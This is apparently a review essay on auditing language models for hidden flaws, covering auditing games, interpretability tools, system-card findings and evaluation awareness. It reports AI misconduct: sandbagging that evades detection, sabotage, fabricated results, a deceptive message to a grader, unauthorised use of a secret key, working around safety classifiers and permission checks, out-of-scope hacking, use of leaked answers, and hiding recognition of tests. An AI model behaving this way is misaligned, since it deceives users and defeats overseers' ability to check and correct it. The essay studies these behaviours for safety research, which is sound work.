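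The design of the feature tool may also have contributed. It returned the same list every time, taken from 50 fixed prompts that mostly ask the model about its secrets and goals. The agent could not run it on its own conversations, for example to find out which features were active while the model discussed a law. Text completion gained about 23 points from better packaging, and nobody has tried similar packaging for features, with an auxiliary model choosing the texts. AuditBench therefore shows that this feature tool added little for this agent, but not that features contain little information. A larger agent might also use the tools better. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, notes that current tools such as activation oracles have not yet given auditing agents clear gains.

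### Methods that start from a named concept

None of the 13 configurations included a linear probe. The closest substitutes were the two kinds of steering, which also depend on labelled examples. One was among the best white-box tools, and the other was the worst tool overall.

Sheshadri and colleagues derived the honesty direction from a single pair of examples. In both, a user asks a fictional parenting adviser whether it plays down parents' worries about their children, as it has been instructed to do. The adviser admits this in one example and denies it in the other. The team subtracted the activations at the end of the denial from those at the end of the admission, and added the result, scaled by 0.75, to the audited model's activations as it wrote. Models steered this way often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent then spent its time on them. The team had chosen the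 steering strength by how often it produced evidence of the true behaviour, a measure that does not penalise false confessions.

The other direction came from a handful of pairs of replies, one opening with words that invite a confession and the other with something bland, such as an offer to help. On the document-trained models with supervised fine-tuning, an agent with this tool beat chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours, the same number as an agent with activation oracles.

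These results can't rank known-concept methods against unsupervised ones, because the success of steering depended so much on which contrast the researchers picked. But they show that a labelled concept can help an auditor who doesn't know what the flaw is. Both directions represented states that could accompany any hidden behaviour, such as being about to confess, rather than anything specific to flattery or Russia. An auditor could use a probe in the same way, by training it on honest and dishonest answers, asking the model about hundreds of possible habits, and investigating the denials that score as dishonest. This would fail if the model didn't know about its own habit and so wasn't lying, as may have been true of the copy of the hidden-objective model.

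The UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging game came closer to such a test. Its detecting team examined five models, of which two were sandbaggers and three were harmless, though some of the harmless ones had odd habits intended to mislead the detectors. According to *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, the team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and running linear probes for deception, and classified only one model correctly. The team recommended deploying only one of the five, and that model was a sandbagger.

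The probes had correctly flagged that model, with high scores across many tests at both of the layers where the team had placed them. But the team did not trust them, because some of the planted habits, such as double negatives, also triggered them, and they failed on the other sandbagger. When the team could also train the models, it found that a single worked example restored the hidden ability. This raised the team's score only to two out of five, because harmless models sometimes improved as well.

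*Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, the AI Security Institute's summary of the game, reports that white-box methods were much more promising than black-box ones, the reverse of AuditBench's result. This is probably because AuditBench's models show their behaviour in text once somebody finds the right prompt, while the sandbaggers had learned to copy the answers of a real, weaker model, so their mistakes looked ordinary to a reader. However, the detecting team knew what flaw it was looking for, so it could aim its probes at a named concept.

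Labels can also help with discovery when they describe whole models. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B to have known behaviours, such as always choosing the cheapest home or playing down fire risks. They then trained a single small add-on that makes any of these copies describe its own behaviour. When they attached it to AuditBench's models, which it had never been trained on, an agent succeeded in 59% of audits, against 53% for the next best tool and 44% for the best white-box one. (These are figures from an earlier version of the benchmark, so they don't quite match the table above.)

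This supervised method finds behaviours nobody had labelled in the audited model, and it did better than the unsupervised tools. But on the open copy of the hidden-objective model, it found only 16 of the 52 biases and never the root cause. It also works less well on behaviours that were already in the model before the copies were made. In a test of two such behaviours, the add-on's reports mentioned them only 8% and 10% of the time, against 22% and 26% when the researchers planted them afterwards. A flaw that arises during a model's main training would be one of these harder-to-detect behaviours.

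### Secrets and saboteurs

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) tested a different kind of planted behaviour, using models trained to use a piece of information but deny having it. One model has a secret word and another has an encoded instruction, both kinds that Karvonen and colleagues used to test activation oracles. The third answers as if it knows the user's gender. A smaller language model then had to guess the secret. It was told what kind of secret to look for, for instance that the model had learned the user's gender, so the task was closer to filling in a blank than to an open search.

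On prompts that asked for the secret directly, the most successful methods were black-box. Prefilling and user sampling gave success rates above 90% for the encoded instruction and the user's gender. The logit lens and sparse autoencoder features also helped on these two, but less. Almost nothing worked on the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that a model can refuse such a question without recalling the secret, so its activations would contain no trace of it. On ordinary conversations, where the model was using its secret, the white-box tools usually raised the guesser's success, while the same readings from the original model mostly did not. The guesser did better with lists of single words than with the names of features, probably because the secrets were so specific.

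Anthropic's January 2026 game used no interpretability tools. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to damage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but did not train them to hide it. Petri produced thousands of test conversations with these three models and two harmless ones, and Bowman had two hours to work out from the results which were which. Bowman classified all five correctly and put the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur.

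Petri's own report identified only one saboteur. Its summaries of individual conversations almost always included the sabotage, but Petri lost this information when it combined thousands of them into an overall report and average scores. The harmless models also misbehaved in unrelated ways, so their averages were hard to tell apart from the saboteurs'. Bowman succeeded by reading the highest-scoring conversations. AuditBench has the same gap, but here it is between black-box evidence and an automated report, so the weakness isn't specific to interpretability tools. A human reader would have found it much harder to catch a model that hid its sabotage or only made mistakes that looked honest.

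### How far planted flaws resemble natural ones

Planted flaws may be easier to read from a model's internals than natural ones. For an early draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained some of their models only on conversations about the secret. This biased the models' activations towards the secret, just as narrow training had biased the activations of Minder and colleagues' models towards the training theme. The bias made white-box tools look unrealistically good on the secret-word model. For the final version, Cywiński and colleagues mixed in ten times as many unrelated conversations.

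*The Model Organism Lottery* reports a similar effect on a larger scale. Most researchers plant a behaviour by fine-tuning a finished model. The paper finds that behaviours are often harder for interpretability tools to detect when they are instead planted during a more realistic training process, or when one model learns them by imitating another.

AuditBench tries to allow for this by varying the training. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded on 51.3% of audits of the easiest kind of model and 22.2% of audits of the hardest. That difference is larger than the one between chat and the best tool. If natural flaws are more like the hardest kind, the ranking of tools by overall average is of little help in finding them, because hardly any tool improved on chat on those models.

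The planted behaviour can also be weaker than its description. Sheshadri and colleagues checked that all 56 models show their behaviour more than ordinary Llama does. They also released a set of smaller models based on Qwen 3 14B, and *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tested 13 of these more strictly. To pass, a model had to show its documented behaviour on more than half of the prompts that should trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen did. Only 7 of the 13 passed. An auditor with a good tool may therefore miss a behaviour because the model rarely shows it. The main AuditBench models use the larger Llama, so their pass rate may differ.

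Training can also plant behaviours that nobody intended. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a mistake in the KTO data had taught some of their models to continue past their own reply and write the user's next message. About a fifth of the audit transcripts they scanned showed this. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments, which is one reason the figures differ between versions of the benchmark. Few studies look for such problems. *How to train your model organism* (2026) lists five properties that researchers could measure, including whether the model keeps its general abilities and whether its activations still look natural. By its count, the study of the hidden-objective game reported only one of the five, the rate of the planted behaviour.

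In other ways, planted flaws may be harder to find. The models in the sandbagging game were trained directly to underperform, so they never had to work out when to do it. A model that came to sandbag by itself might have to reason about it in writing, which a person could read. It might also have a clearer internal representation of what it was doing, which a probe could detect more easily.

The most direct evidence comes from a test on behaviours that nobody planted. *Would this change your answer?* describes a system that runs a model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and has a language model look for anything unexpected in the responses. An investigator agent then edits the prompt to find out what causes the behaviour. In one case, when explaining a function called "randomNum(max, min)", Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the function's output range in 26 of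 30 responses. After the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. The model had apparently relied on the names instead of doing the arithmetic.

The researchers used thousands of such experiments to test interpretability tools. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a proposed edit, then predicted whether the edit would change the behaviour. In some conditions it could also consult sparse autoencoder features, a natural language autoencoder or an activation oracle, up to five times per question. None of these tools improved its predictions for either of the two models under study. The result was the same with predictors from OpenAI and Google, and after Claude Fable 5 worked overnight to find better prompts and settings for the tools.

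The tools influenced the predictor's answers, but misled it about as often as they helped. Their output usually mentioned both what the edit would change and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected the two. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. The agent in AuditBench had the same difficulty with the programming features, which gave it a topic but not the rule.

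This test is about explaining a behaviour that somebody has already noticed, so it is weaker evidence about discovery. But the behaviours were also noticed without interpretability tools: a language model, typically Claude Opus 4.6, read the 30 responses to each prompt and flagged whatever looked odd, without access to activations.

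## What have these methods found in models with nothing planted in them?

In the "randomNum" case, noticing the model's unexpected behaviour and finding its cause were separate steps. Audits of planted flaws tend to merge these steps, because whoever planted the flaw already knows both the behaviour and its cause.

Nobody knows in advance what these methods should find in production models, which companies train for release. Anthropic has published the most detailed cases, from its audits of Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) and Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026). In most cases, the odd behaviour was visible in the model's output, and a tool that reads activations suggested the cause. This still counts as discovery in Peng and colleagues' sense, because the researchers did not know the cause beforehand.

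### English prompts, Russian answers

Early checkpoints of Opus 4.6 (versions saved partway through training) sometimes answered an English message in Russian, Spanish or Arabic. The replies didn't show why. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied five conversations that had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, using their natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes activations in sentences. These descriptions are sometimes false. They counted how often the descriptions mentioned each language and found that the language of the eventual reply appeared well before the model began to write in it.

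In the Russian conversation, the model seemed fixated, on very slight evidence, on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. The user mentioned vodka, but the descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still replied in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

This suggested a fault in the training data. If someone had translated Russian users' prompts into English but left the replies in Russian, a model trained on many such pairs would learn to guess a user's native language from faint traces in the English. The researchers later found training data that matched this description.

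The confirmation is unusually good because the faulty pairs exist whether or not the NLA's sentences are accurate. It would be stronger if someone removed the pairs, retrained the model and found that the switching stopped. There was probably a simpler way to find the pairs, too. An engineer puzzled by Russian answers to English questions might have thought to write a script comparing the language of each prompt with the language of its reply, which would have found them. The NLA's contribution was to prompt that idea early.

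### The tool that was off by one

The second case came from automated test conversations, in which Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored a tool's result when it was surprising. In one test, the user asked the model to run code to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491. The researchers had rigged the code tool to return 492. The model answered 491 without mentioning the conflict, although it had instructions to report results accurately.

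The answer was correct, but a user would have assumed it came from the code. The model might have been deceiving the user or just relying on its own arithmetic. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it used the tool and went back to that number when it replied. They also mentioned deception and incorrectness, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model registered the discrepancy at that point and had not planned to deceive.

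They checked this account with an attribution graph. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, and a feature for numbers ending in 92 was active on the tool's output. Both influenced the answer, but the features for 91 had more influence. A graph can show which earlier tokens the model drew on, which an NLA cannot do because it describes one activation at a time.

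The graph supports the claim about arithmetic much better than the claim about deception, which depends on where a word appeared in text that often contains errors. A black-box experiment could also have helped with the arithmetic claim. If the problem were too long for the model to solve without code, the model would have no earlier answer to go back to and should report the tool's wrong number.

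Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present the case as a workflow in which an NLA quickly suggests an explanation, and a more laborious method then tests it.

### A message for the grader

The third case comes from the training of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic first described it in the model's system card, its published report on tests of the model. The instructions for a programming task prohibited macros, shorthand commands that expand into longer code. The model used one anyway and defined a variable, "No_macro_used=True", at the top of its script. The NLA's descriptions mentioned a grader that would check the work and called the variable a way to mislead it. The model's written output never mentioned a grader.

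A careful reader of the script could have seen the macro and the line denying it, but couldn't have told from the script whether the line was an honest mistake, perhaps left over from an earlier draft, or was meant for an automatic checker. The difference matters to a developer because a model that writes messages to its grader has learned something bad from the way training rewards it.

For a test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned to a much simpler situation and a different model. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, after telling it in its standing instructions that even numbers would earn a reward:

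reward(x) = 0.2 if x is even, and 0 otherwise

Without the reward, the model always gave an odd number. With it, the model almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward, although the NLA's descriptions did. The researchers edited those descriptions to mention a penalty for even numbers. They then steered the model at a single token of the instructions, using the method that had changed the rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse". Odd answers became much more common, more so than when the researchers added a random vector. The model still always answered with a number, so the steering had not simply disrupted it.

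This is good evidence that the descriptions captured information the model was using, because when the edit changed what the reward was for, the model's choice changed to match. But the behaviour was fragile. Changing the size of the reward changed how often the model gave even numbers, and the experiment apparently does not work on the public version of Opus 4.6. The experiment also doesn't establish what Mythos Preview was doing when it wrote "No_macro_used=True", since the interpretation of that output still depends on the NLA's own sentences.

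In another case, which Anthropic calls answer thrashing, Opus 4.6 would repeatedly calculate the right answer to a problem, such as 24, and then write a wrong one, such as 48, while sounding more and more frustrated. Before using the NLA, the team already suspected that the model had memorised maths problems with incorrect answers. The NLA helped them trace the behaviour to the training data.

### What interpretability added to the system cards

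Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 describes its use of activation oracles, attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features as an experiment with practical tools. By the summer, interpretability methods were a regular part of Anthropic's audits. The June card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Behavioural tests revealed these actions, and interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware it was overstepping as it acted.

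The July card for Claude Opus 5 used an agent with an NLA, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model that the company released in September, describes the same kind of procedure:

1. Behavioural monitoring flags conversations that look concerning. Most of those examined came from an early version of the model.
2. An investigator based on Claude reads each conversation with the help of an NLA, and looks for places where the model's internal state differs from what it wrote or goes beyond what its behaviour shows.
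3. Claude groups the findings into patterns, and people review them.

The procedure produced ten patterns, including these:

| What a reader of the conversation can see | What the NLA's descriptions suggested |
|---|---|
| The model reports results that it made up | It represented them as made up |
| The model takes a consequential action that nobody asked for | It represented the user as having approved |
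| The model breaks a rule and describes this as routine | It represented the action as wrong or against the rules |
| The model reasons at length about a harmful action, then takes it | It had decided before it started reasoning |
| The model leaves a caveat out of its answer | It represented the caveat as important |
| The model answers questions about its inner states | It treated the answers as rehearsed |

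A model might act without permission because it wrongly represents the user as having agreed, or because it knows the rule and ignores it. In the first case it needs to keep better track of what users have said, but the second is much more worrying. The output may look the same in both cases, so a correct explanation from inside the model could be most useful here.

In one example from the card, Mythos 5.1 was rewriting the computer opponent in a browser game, in a chat where it could not run code. It offered two strategies and reported that "in my runs v2 wins decisively". A reader can tell that this is false, because there were no runs. At those tokens the NLA described the model as inventing an experiment, which suggests a lie instead of confusion. But the activation may have contained only the information that no code had run and that the text claimed otherwise, and the verbalizer may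 have added the word "fabricated".

In another conversation, the model spent many simulated months talking to a user who had become heavily dependent on it. It behaved well, declining to make the user's major decisions and recommending a therapist. The internal method's descriptions at several tokens referred to the conversation as a graded exercise, although nobody had mentioned a test and the model's behaviour did not reveal this. The descriptions were correct, since the conversation was part of Anthropic's automated audit. Much later, the model's written reasoning briefly mentioned that the scenario might be a roleplay or a test, which is some independent support for the descriptions.

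Anthropic concluded that the ten patterns were consistent with what it had seen in earlier models and that none pointed to a significant misalignment concern. The search was limited in scope because all the activations came from the early version of the model and the investigator mostly read conversations that monitoring had already flagged.

NLAs need a lot of computation, which helps to explain that choice. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation it describes, so describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation would take about five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for much longer conversations, and those in production audits are often longer. In practice, a behavioural monitor therefore selects which activations to examine. Sparse autoencoders and linear probes need far less computation and might be able to cover every token.

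Interpretability plays a smaller part at OpenAI. In 2025, its researchers used features to find the "toxic persona" behind emergent misalignment. But the alignment section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) relies on behavioural tests and on monitors that read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Activation monitoring appears only among the alternatives the company is investigating.

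The same card gives a reason to want one. GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is shorter than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to contain incriminating information. Astra is also better at controlling its chain of thought. It followed instructions about its reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, in 60.9% of medium-length chains of thought, compared with 16.1% for Sol. In one example, it filled its reasoning with a description of a sunlit desk, as instructed, and still answered a history question correctly. If this trend continues, auditors will learn less and less from reading a model's chain of thought.

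Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, made a similar point the week Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came out. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wrote that auditing "is starting to get really hard" and that keeping up will require new techniques, such as those based on interpretability.

### Behaviours found without looking inside

Testers found most of the worrying behaviour in recent production models without reading any activations. In *Gram*, Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar (2026) describe an automated auditing system that Google DeepMind built to test how readily AI agents commit sabotage. They ran Gemini models through 17 simulated jobs that gave the models a reason to sabotage something, and the models misbehaved in about 2% to 3% of runs.

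In *Gram*, an investigator agent also made targeted changes to the scenarios and reran them to see what drove the misbehaviour. Many cases came from what the researchers call overeagerness, meaning the models played a role too enthusiastically or pursued a goal too hard. Making the scenarios more realistic and removing nudges towards misbehaviour tended to bring the rate close to zero. So researchers can sometimes explain a behaviour by experimenting on the inputs alone, as they did in the "randomNum" case by renaming two parameters.

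The result is only partly reassuring about ordinary use. A near-zero rate in a realistic scenario could mean that the models rarely sabotage anything, or that the revised scenarios no longer gave them much reason to. Only the first explanation would reassure a company whose agents sometimes face such pressures.

Other behavioural findings were harder to dismiss as artefacts. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) was measuring how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete when it found so much cheating by the model that it could not measure it properly. After METR threw out the attempts that involved cheating, it had no data left for several of the most informative long tasks. Its estimate was 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

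OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to its coding agent, Codex, and had the new model write the next turn. A monitor flagged 34 of GPT-6 Astra's turns as seriously misaligned, compared with 73 of Sol's. In one of Astra's, the user had asked it to look into duplicate notifications. Astra found a running service's secret key and used it without authorisation to read Slack messages.

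Anthropic monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1 and found the model working around safety classifiers and broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the completions examined. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports similar attempts at a similar rate. In a separate test, Anthropic left the solution to a coding task in the files. In 70.1% of cases, Mythos 5.1 used a leaked answer without telling the user.

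The three companies explain much of this in the same way. OpenAI attributes misbehaviour in coding to eagerness to finish the task and to reading the user's permission too broadly. Anthropic concluded that its models were trying to complete the user's task, not pursuing goals of their own. This resembles the overeagerness in *Gram*. The companies could reach this explanation by running experiments and reading what models wrote. It also best fits the visible behaviour, so a model with a hidden goal that acted the same way would probably get the same diagnosis.

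### Why a clean audit proves little

In an auditing game, researchers know which objective was planted, so if an agent finds it in 15% of its runs, they know the agent missed it in the other 85%. Nobody has a complete list of a production model's problems, so nobody can calculate how many an audit missed. Claims about what a model believes or intends are even harder to check, because nobody can observe a belief directly and compare it with an NLA's description.

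The results of the games do give a rough idea of how little a clean audit proves. Suppose, as an invented starting point, that one model in ten has a serious hidden objective, and that an audit would find it 15% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the probability of a hidden objective falls only from 10% to about 8.6%:

(0.1 × 0.85) / (0.1 × 0.85 + 0.9) ≈ 0.086

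Nobody knows whether a real flaw would be easier or harder to find than the planted one, so even the 15% figure is a guess.

Audits can also miss behaviour because it is rare. Anthropic's automated audit of Mythos 5.1 ran about 4,100 investigations. An audit of that size would have about a 5% chance of missing a behaviour that appears in one of every 1,400 investigations, and about a 96% chance of missing one that appears in one of every 100,000. A model that has a million similar conversations a day would still show the rarer behaviour about ten times daily.

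A model might exploit this by misbehaving so rarely that a limited test would be unlikely to catch it. Anthropic tested whether its models could do so by telling them to take a particular action 1% of the time. When Mythos 5.1 had no source of randomness and no procedure to follow, it never took the action in 4,000 attempts, though following the instruction would have meant taking it about 40 times. So the model does not seem able to act at a chosen low rate without help. But a behaviour can also be rare because its trigger is rare, even if the model cannot control how often it acts.

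OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra and Sol extremely hard hacking exercises and planted a second, easier target that was off limits. Sol launched substantial attacks on the forbidden target in 55.4% of attempts, and Astra in none. But Astra did go outside the intended scope in another test, where the UK AI Security Institute ran simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the rules did not mention the internet, Astra went out of scope in 60 of 499 runs, in some cases by trying to slip malicious code into other people's open-source software. When the rules more explicitly forbade internet access, it went out of scope in 2 of 500.

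Astra's reasoning often included the possibility that the environment was simulated, and it sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies in the simulation. The institute doesn't yet know how much this affected the model's behaviour. A few days after launch, OpenAI added a note to its card that finding no failures in its tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

Null results on sandbagging deserve particular caution. Anthropic had a language model review 800 transcripts of Mythos 5.1 taking dangerous-capability tests, and the reviewer found no sign that Mythos 5.1 was deliberately doing badly. But reading transcripts did not help the detecting team much in the AI Security Institute's sandbagging game. OpenAI also found that Astra, when told to underperform, could do so without alerting monitors built to catch sandbagging.

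A method ecologists use to count animals can also estimate how much a search has missed. Suppose, with invented figures, that a behavioural audit finds 20 problems in a model, a separate internal audit finds 10, and 5 appear on both lists. If the two searches are independent, the behavioural audit has caught half of what the internal audit found, so it has probably caught about half of everything, and the model has about 40 problems in all. Current audits do not allow this calculation, because the NLA mostly reads conversations that behavioural monitoring has already flagged, so the two lists are bound to overlap. Running the NLA on a random sample of ordinary conversations would make the searches more independent, but it would take a lot of computation, and most of the conversations would probably be uninteresting.

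## What if the concept is known but no labelled data isolates it?

Auditors already suspect that a model might recognise a test, but they lack activations labelled by whether it did. Peng and colleagues assign features to discovering unknown concepts and probes to detecting known ones. This problem fits neither category, because the concept is known but nobody can train a probe for it and be sure what the probe has learned.

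### Two mechanisms with the same answers

In the discussion of Google DeepMind's negative results on sparse autoencoders, Marks guessed that only about 35% of interpretability's expected value lies in finding problems nobody anticipated. He sees most of the value in "enabling oversight of cognition, despite not having data that isolates that cognition". He works on this at Anthropic, where he leads a team whose goal is to judge AI systems by whether their internal processes look suspicious, instead of by how good their answers look (according to *Samuel Marks*, a profile from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers).

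One of his examples is a model that answers questions. It could work by reporting what it believes, or by reporting what it thinks the human believes. Asked for the capital of France, it answers "Paris" either way. But suppose it reviews a program with a bug that the person grading the review has missed. A model that reports its own belief mentions the bug, while one that reports the human's belief calls the program correct and gets a better grade. Collecting more graded answers doesn't help, because the two mechanisms give the same answer when the grader is right, and reporting the human's belief gets the better grade when the grader is wrong.

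A linear probe has the same problem with much simpler data. Suppose we want to detect nurses from an activation with two numbers, the first equal to 1 if a biography describes a woman and the second equal to 1 if it describes a nurse. The training set contains only female nurses, (1, 1), and male professors, (0, 0). The weights (1, 0), which use only gender, and the weights (0, 1), which use only the job, both separate the two groups perfectly. The training set gives no basis for choosing between them, but only the second probe correctly classifies a male nurse, (0, 1).

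Marks therefore doubted that DeepMind's probing test measured what matters. He thought a fairer test would let a person use the features' meanings to decide which ones a classifier may rely on.

### Removing gender without gender labels

Marks and his co-authors had already tried this in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), using Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies labelled by job and gender. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small open language model, using only male professors and female nurses, then tested it on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. Its answers matched the person's job 61.9% of the time and their gender 87.4% of the time. Because the four groups are the same size, these figures imply that it got the job right for about 99% of male professors and female nurses, and for about 25% of female professors and male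 nurses.

Their remedy, called SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Calculate which sparse autoencoder features contribute most to the classifier's accuracy on the biased biographies. This gave 67 features.
2. Have a person read the texts that activate each feature most strongly, and the words it makes more likely, and decide whether it is relevant to the job. The researchers judged 55 features irrelevant, including one that promotes female-associated language in biographies of women.
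3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. If needed, retrain the classifier on the same biased biographies with those features still switched off.

None of these steps uses a gender label. In the results below, "worst group" means the classifier's lowest accuracy on any of the four groups.

| Classifier | Matches job | Matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on biased biographies | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
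| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced biographies | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

With retraining, SHIFT did as well on average as a classifier trained on the balanced data. Concept bottleneck probing, which classifies a text by how closely its activation matches a list of named concepts, also needs no gender labels and achieved most of the same improvement. The researchers also tried SHIFT with individual neurons but had to abandon it because they could interpret almost none of them.

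The paper presents SHIFT as working even when nobody knows the unwanted signal in advance. But Marks was later unsure that interpretability is useful for discovering such signals, and thought the impressive part was removing one that is already known.

### Deleting the gendered words

The post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* tested a much simpler method, which was to delete pronouns and gendered titles from the biased biographies and train an ordinary linear probe on the remaining text. Using activations from layer 1, the probe got 93.7% of jobs right, with 89.2% for the worst group. At layer 4, which SHIFT's classifier had used, the probe got 86.5%. SHIFT with retraining is still more accurate at that layer, but anyone with this problem could use layer 1 instead.

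They also found that SHIFT had been doing something similar to deleting words. Ten of the 55 features came from the embedding layer, where the model has looked up each token but not yet processed it. Removing only those ten gave 85.6%, compared with 88.5% for removing all 55.

Marks agreed that deleting words matches SHIFT on this task, and worried that SHIFT might fail wherever deleting words would fail. He still thinks the argument for the method stands. But gender is unusually easy to remove because it shows up in a short list of words, and no such list exists for "what the grader believes". Later work has not settled whether SHIFT works where deleting words fails. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) replaced the human reader with a language model and improved biased classifiers for both Pythia-70M and Google's larger Gemma-2-2B. *Scalable Circuit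 Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) chose the features in much less computing time than SHIFT, but tested its method on the same biographies.

Having a person interpret the features creates its own problem. A commenter in an online discussion, *Hard DBIC*, pointed out that the texts used to interpret the features came from the Pile, which probably includes male nurses and female professors. If so, SHIFT had some help from data that separates the two concepts, though without labels. Marks replied that he strongly expected the biased biographies alone to be enough for interpreting the features. That is plausible for gender but less so for belief, because most things that people believe about everyday matters are true. A feature for "true" and a feature for "people think this is true" would be active on nearly the same texts, so a person would have trouble telling which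 one to remove.

### Can researchers make the missing data?

Another reply to Marks questioned whether the problem would come up in practice, because anyone willing to put a lot of effort into interpretability could create the missing data instead. This is clearly right for the biographies, since somebody could collect biographies of male nurses.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) created such data for a case closer to Marks's example. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 31 multiple-choice questions in a row. A black square marked the right answer to the first 30 and a wrong answer to the last. When the model got the last question wrong, they asked it again without the square. If the answer changed, the square had misled the model, and if not, the model had made an ordinary mistake. This labels why the model gave its answer without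 anyone having to read its activations.

The experiment works because the researchers knew the right answer and planted the cue themselves. In the cases that worry Marks, the human graders are wrong, and nobody may know which cue the model is using. So the objection is strong for problems that people can reproduce on purpose, but weaker for questions too hard for people to grade.

Bazzani and Mossing used their labels to test natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe activations in sentences. A language model read an NLA's description of the activation at the last square and judged whether the square had misled Qwen. The scores rose early in the NLA's training and then stopped improving. Design changes that improved results on most of their other tests did not help. They suggest this may be because activations contain little information about what a model would have done in a different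 situation, in which case no tool that reads activations would do much better.

### Does the model know it is being tested?

Evaluation awareness is the case that developers most need to solve. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, the test is worthless, and how often a model mentions being tested is an unreliable measure of how often it recognises tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites UK AI Security Institute figures for two successive models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. When asked after an interaction whether they had been tested, Opus 4.6 recognised 45.5% of tests and Opus 4.5 recognised 12.5%. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

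Denamganaï argues that a tool that reads activations can outperform a careful reader of the transcript only on questions the transcript does not settle. Whether the model noticed a test is one such question, but the obvious labels for it are wrong, because the dataset a prompt came from shows only whether the prompt was part of a test.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, showed that a probe trained on such labels can learn a prompt's format instead of whether the prompt is a test. The usual training set contrasts benchmark questions with ordinary chats. A probe trained this way on Llama 3.1 8B classified 98.8% of benchmark questions as tests. But it also classified 94.5% of ordinary users' requests as tests after a language model rewrote them as benchmark questions, for example with four answer options. When Devbunova trained a second probe on data in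 which both tests and ordinary requests appeared in both formats, that probe misclassified 7.2% of the rewritten requests.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes this second result as recovering a genuine signal of context. But the informal "tests" were opening lines from a dataset of dialogues, and the informal requests came from a different collection, so the probe may have learned to tell the collections apart. Neither probe classified any prompt from two well-known sets of harmful requests as a test, although researchers built those sets to test models.

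Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, avoided the problem of format by using 16 pairs of prompts that differ in whether they announce a real user or an AI evaluator. In each of six open models, the resulting probe separated test prompts from real conversations with an AUC above 0.7 at its best layer. However, the correlation between the probe's score on a prompt and whether the model mentioned a test never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models a random direction did at least as well. This could mean that the models noticed tests without mentioning them, or that the probe detected something else. The models also rarely mentioned tests, which left little to correlate with. Still, when Heidari and colleagues pushed the activations of four models towards the evaluation side of the probe's direction, three became more likely to mention being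 evaluated.

### Reading awareness from descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their NLA to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 thought it was being evaluated without saying so. From each transcript they picked 50 random tokens of the model's response, had the NLA describe the activation at each one, and had a language model check the descriptions for these signs. They flagged a transcript if at least one description was positive. On 186 descriptions that two of the researchers graded by hand, the language model agreed with them 97% of the time.

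One of the tests tempts the model to blackmail an engineer who plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 decided against blackmail and never mentioned a test, but the NLA's description included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

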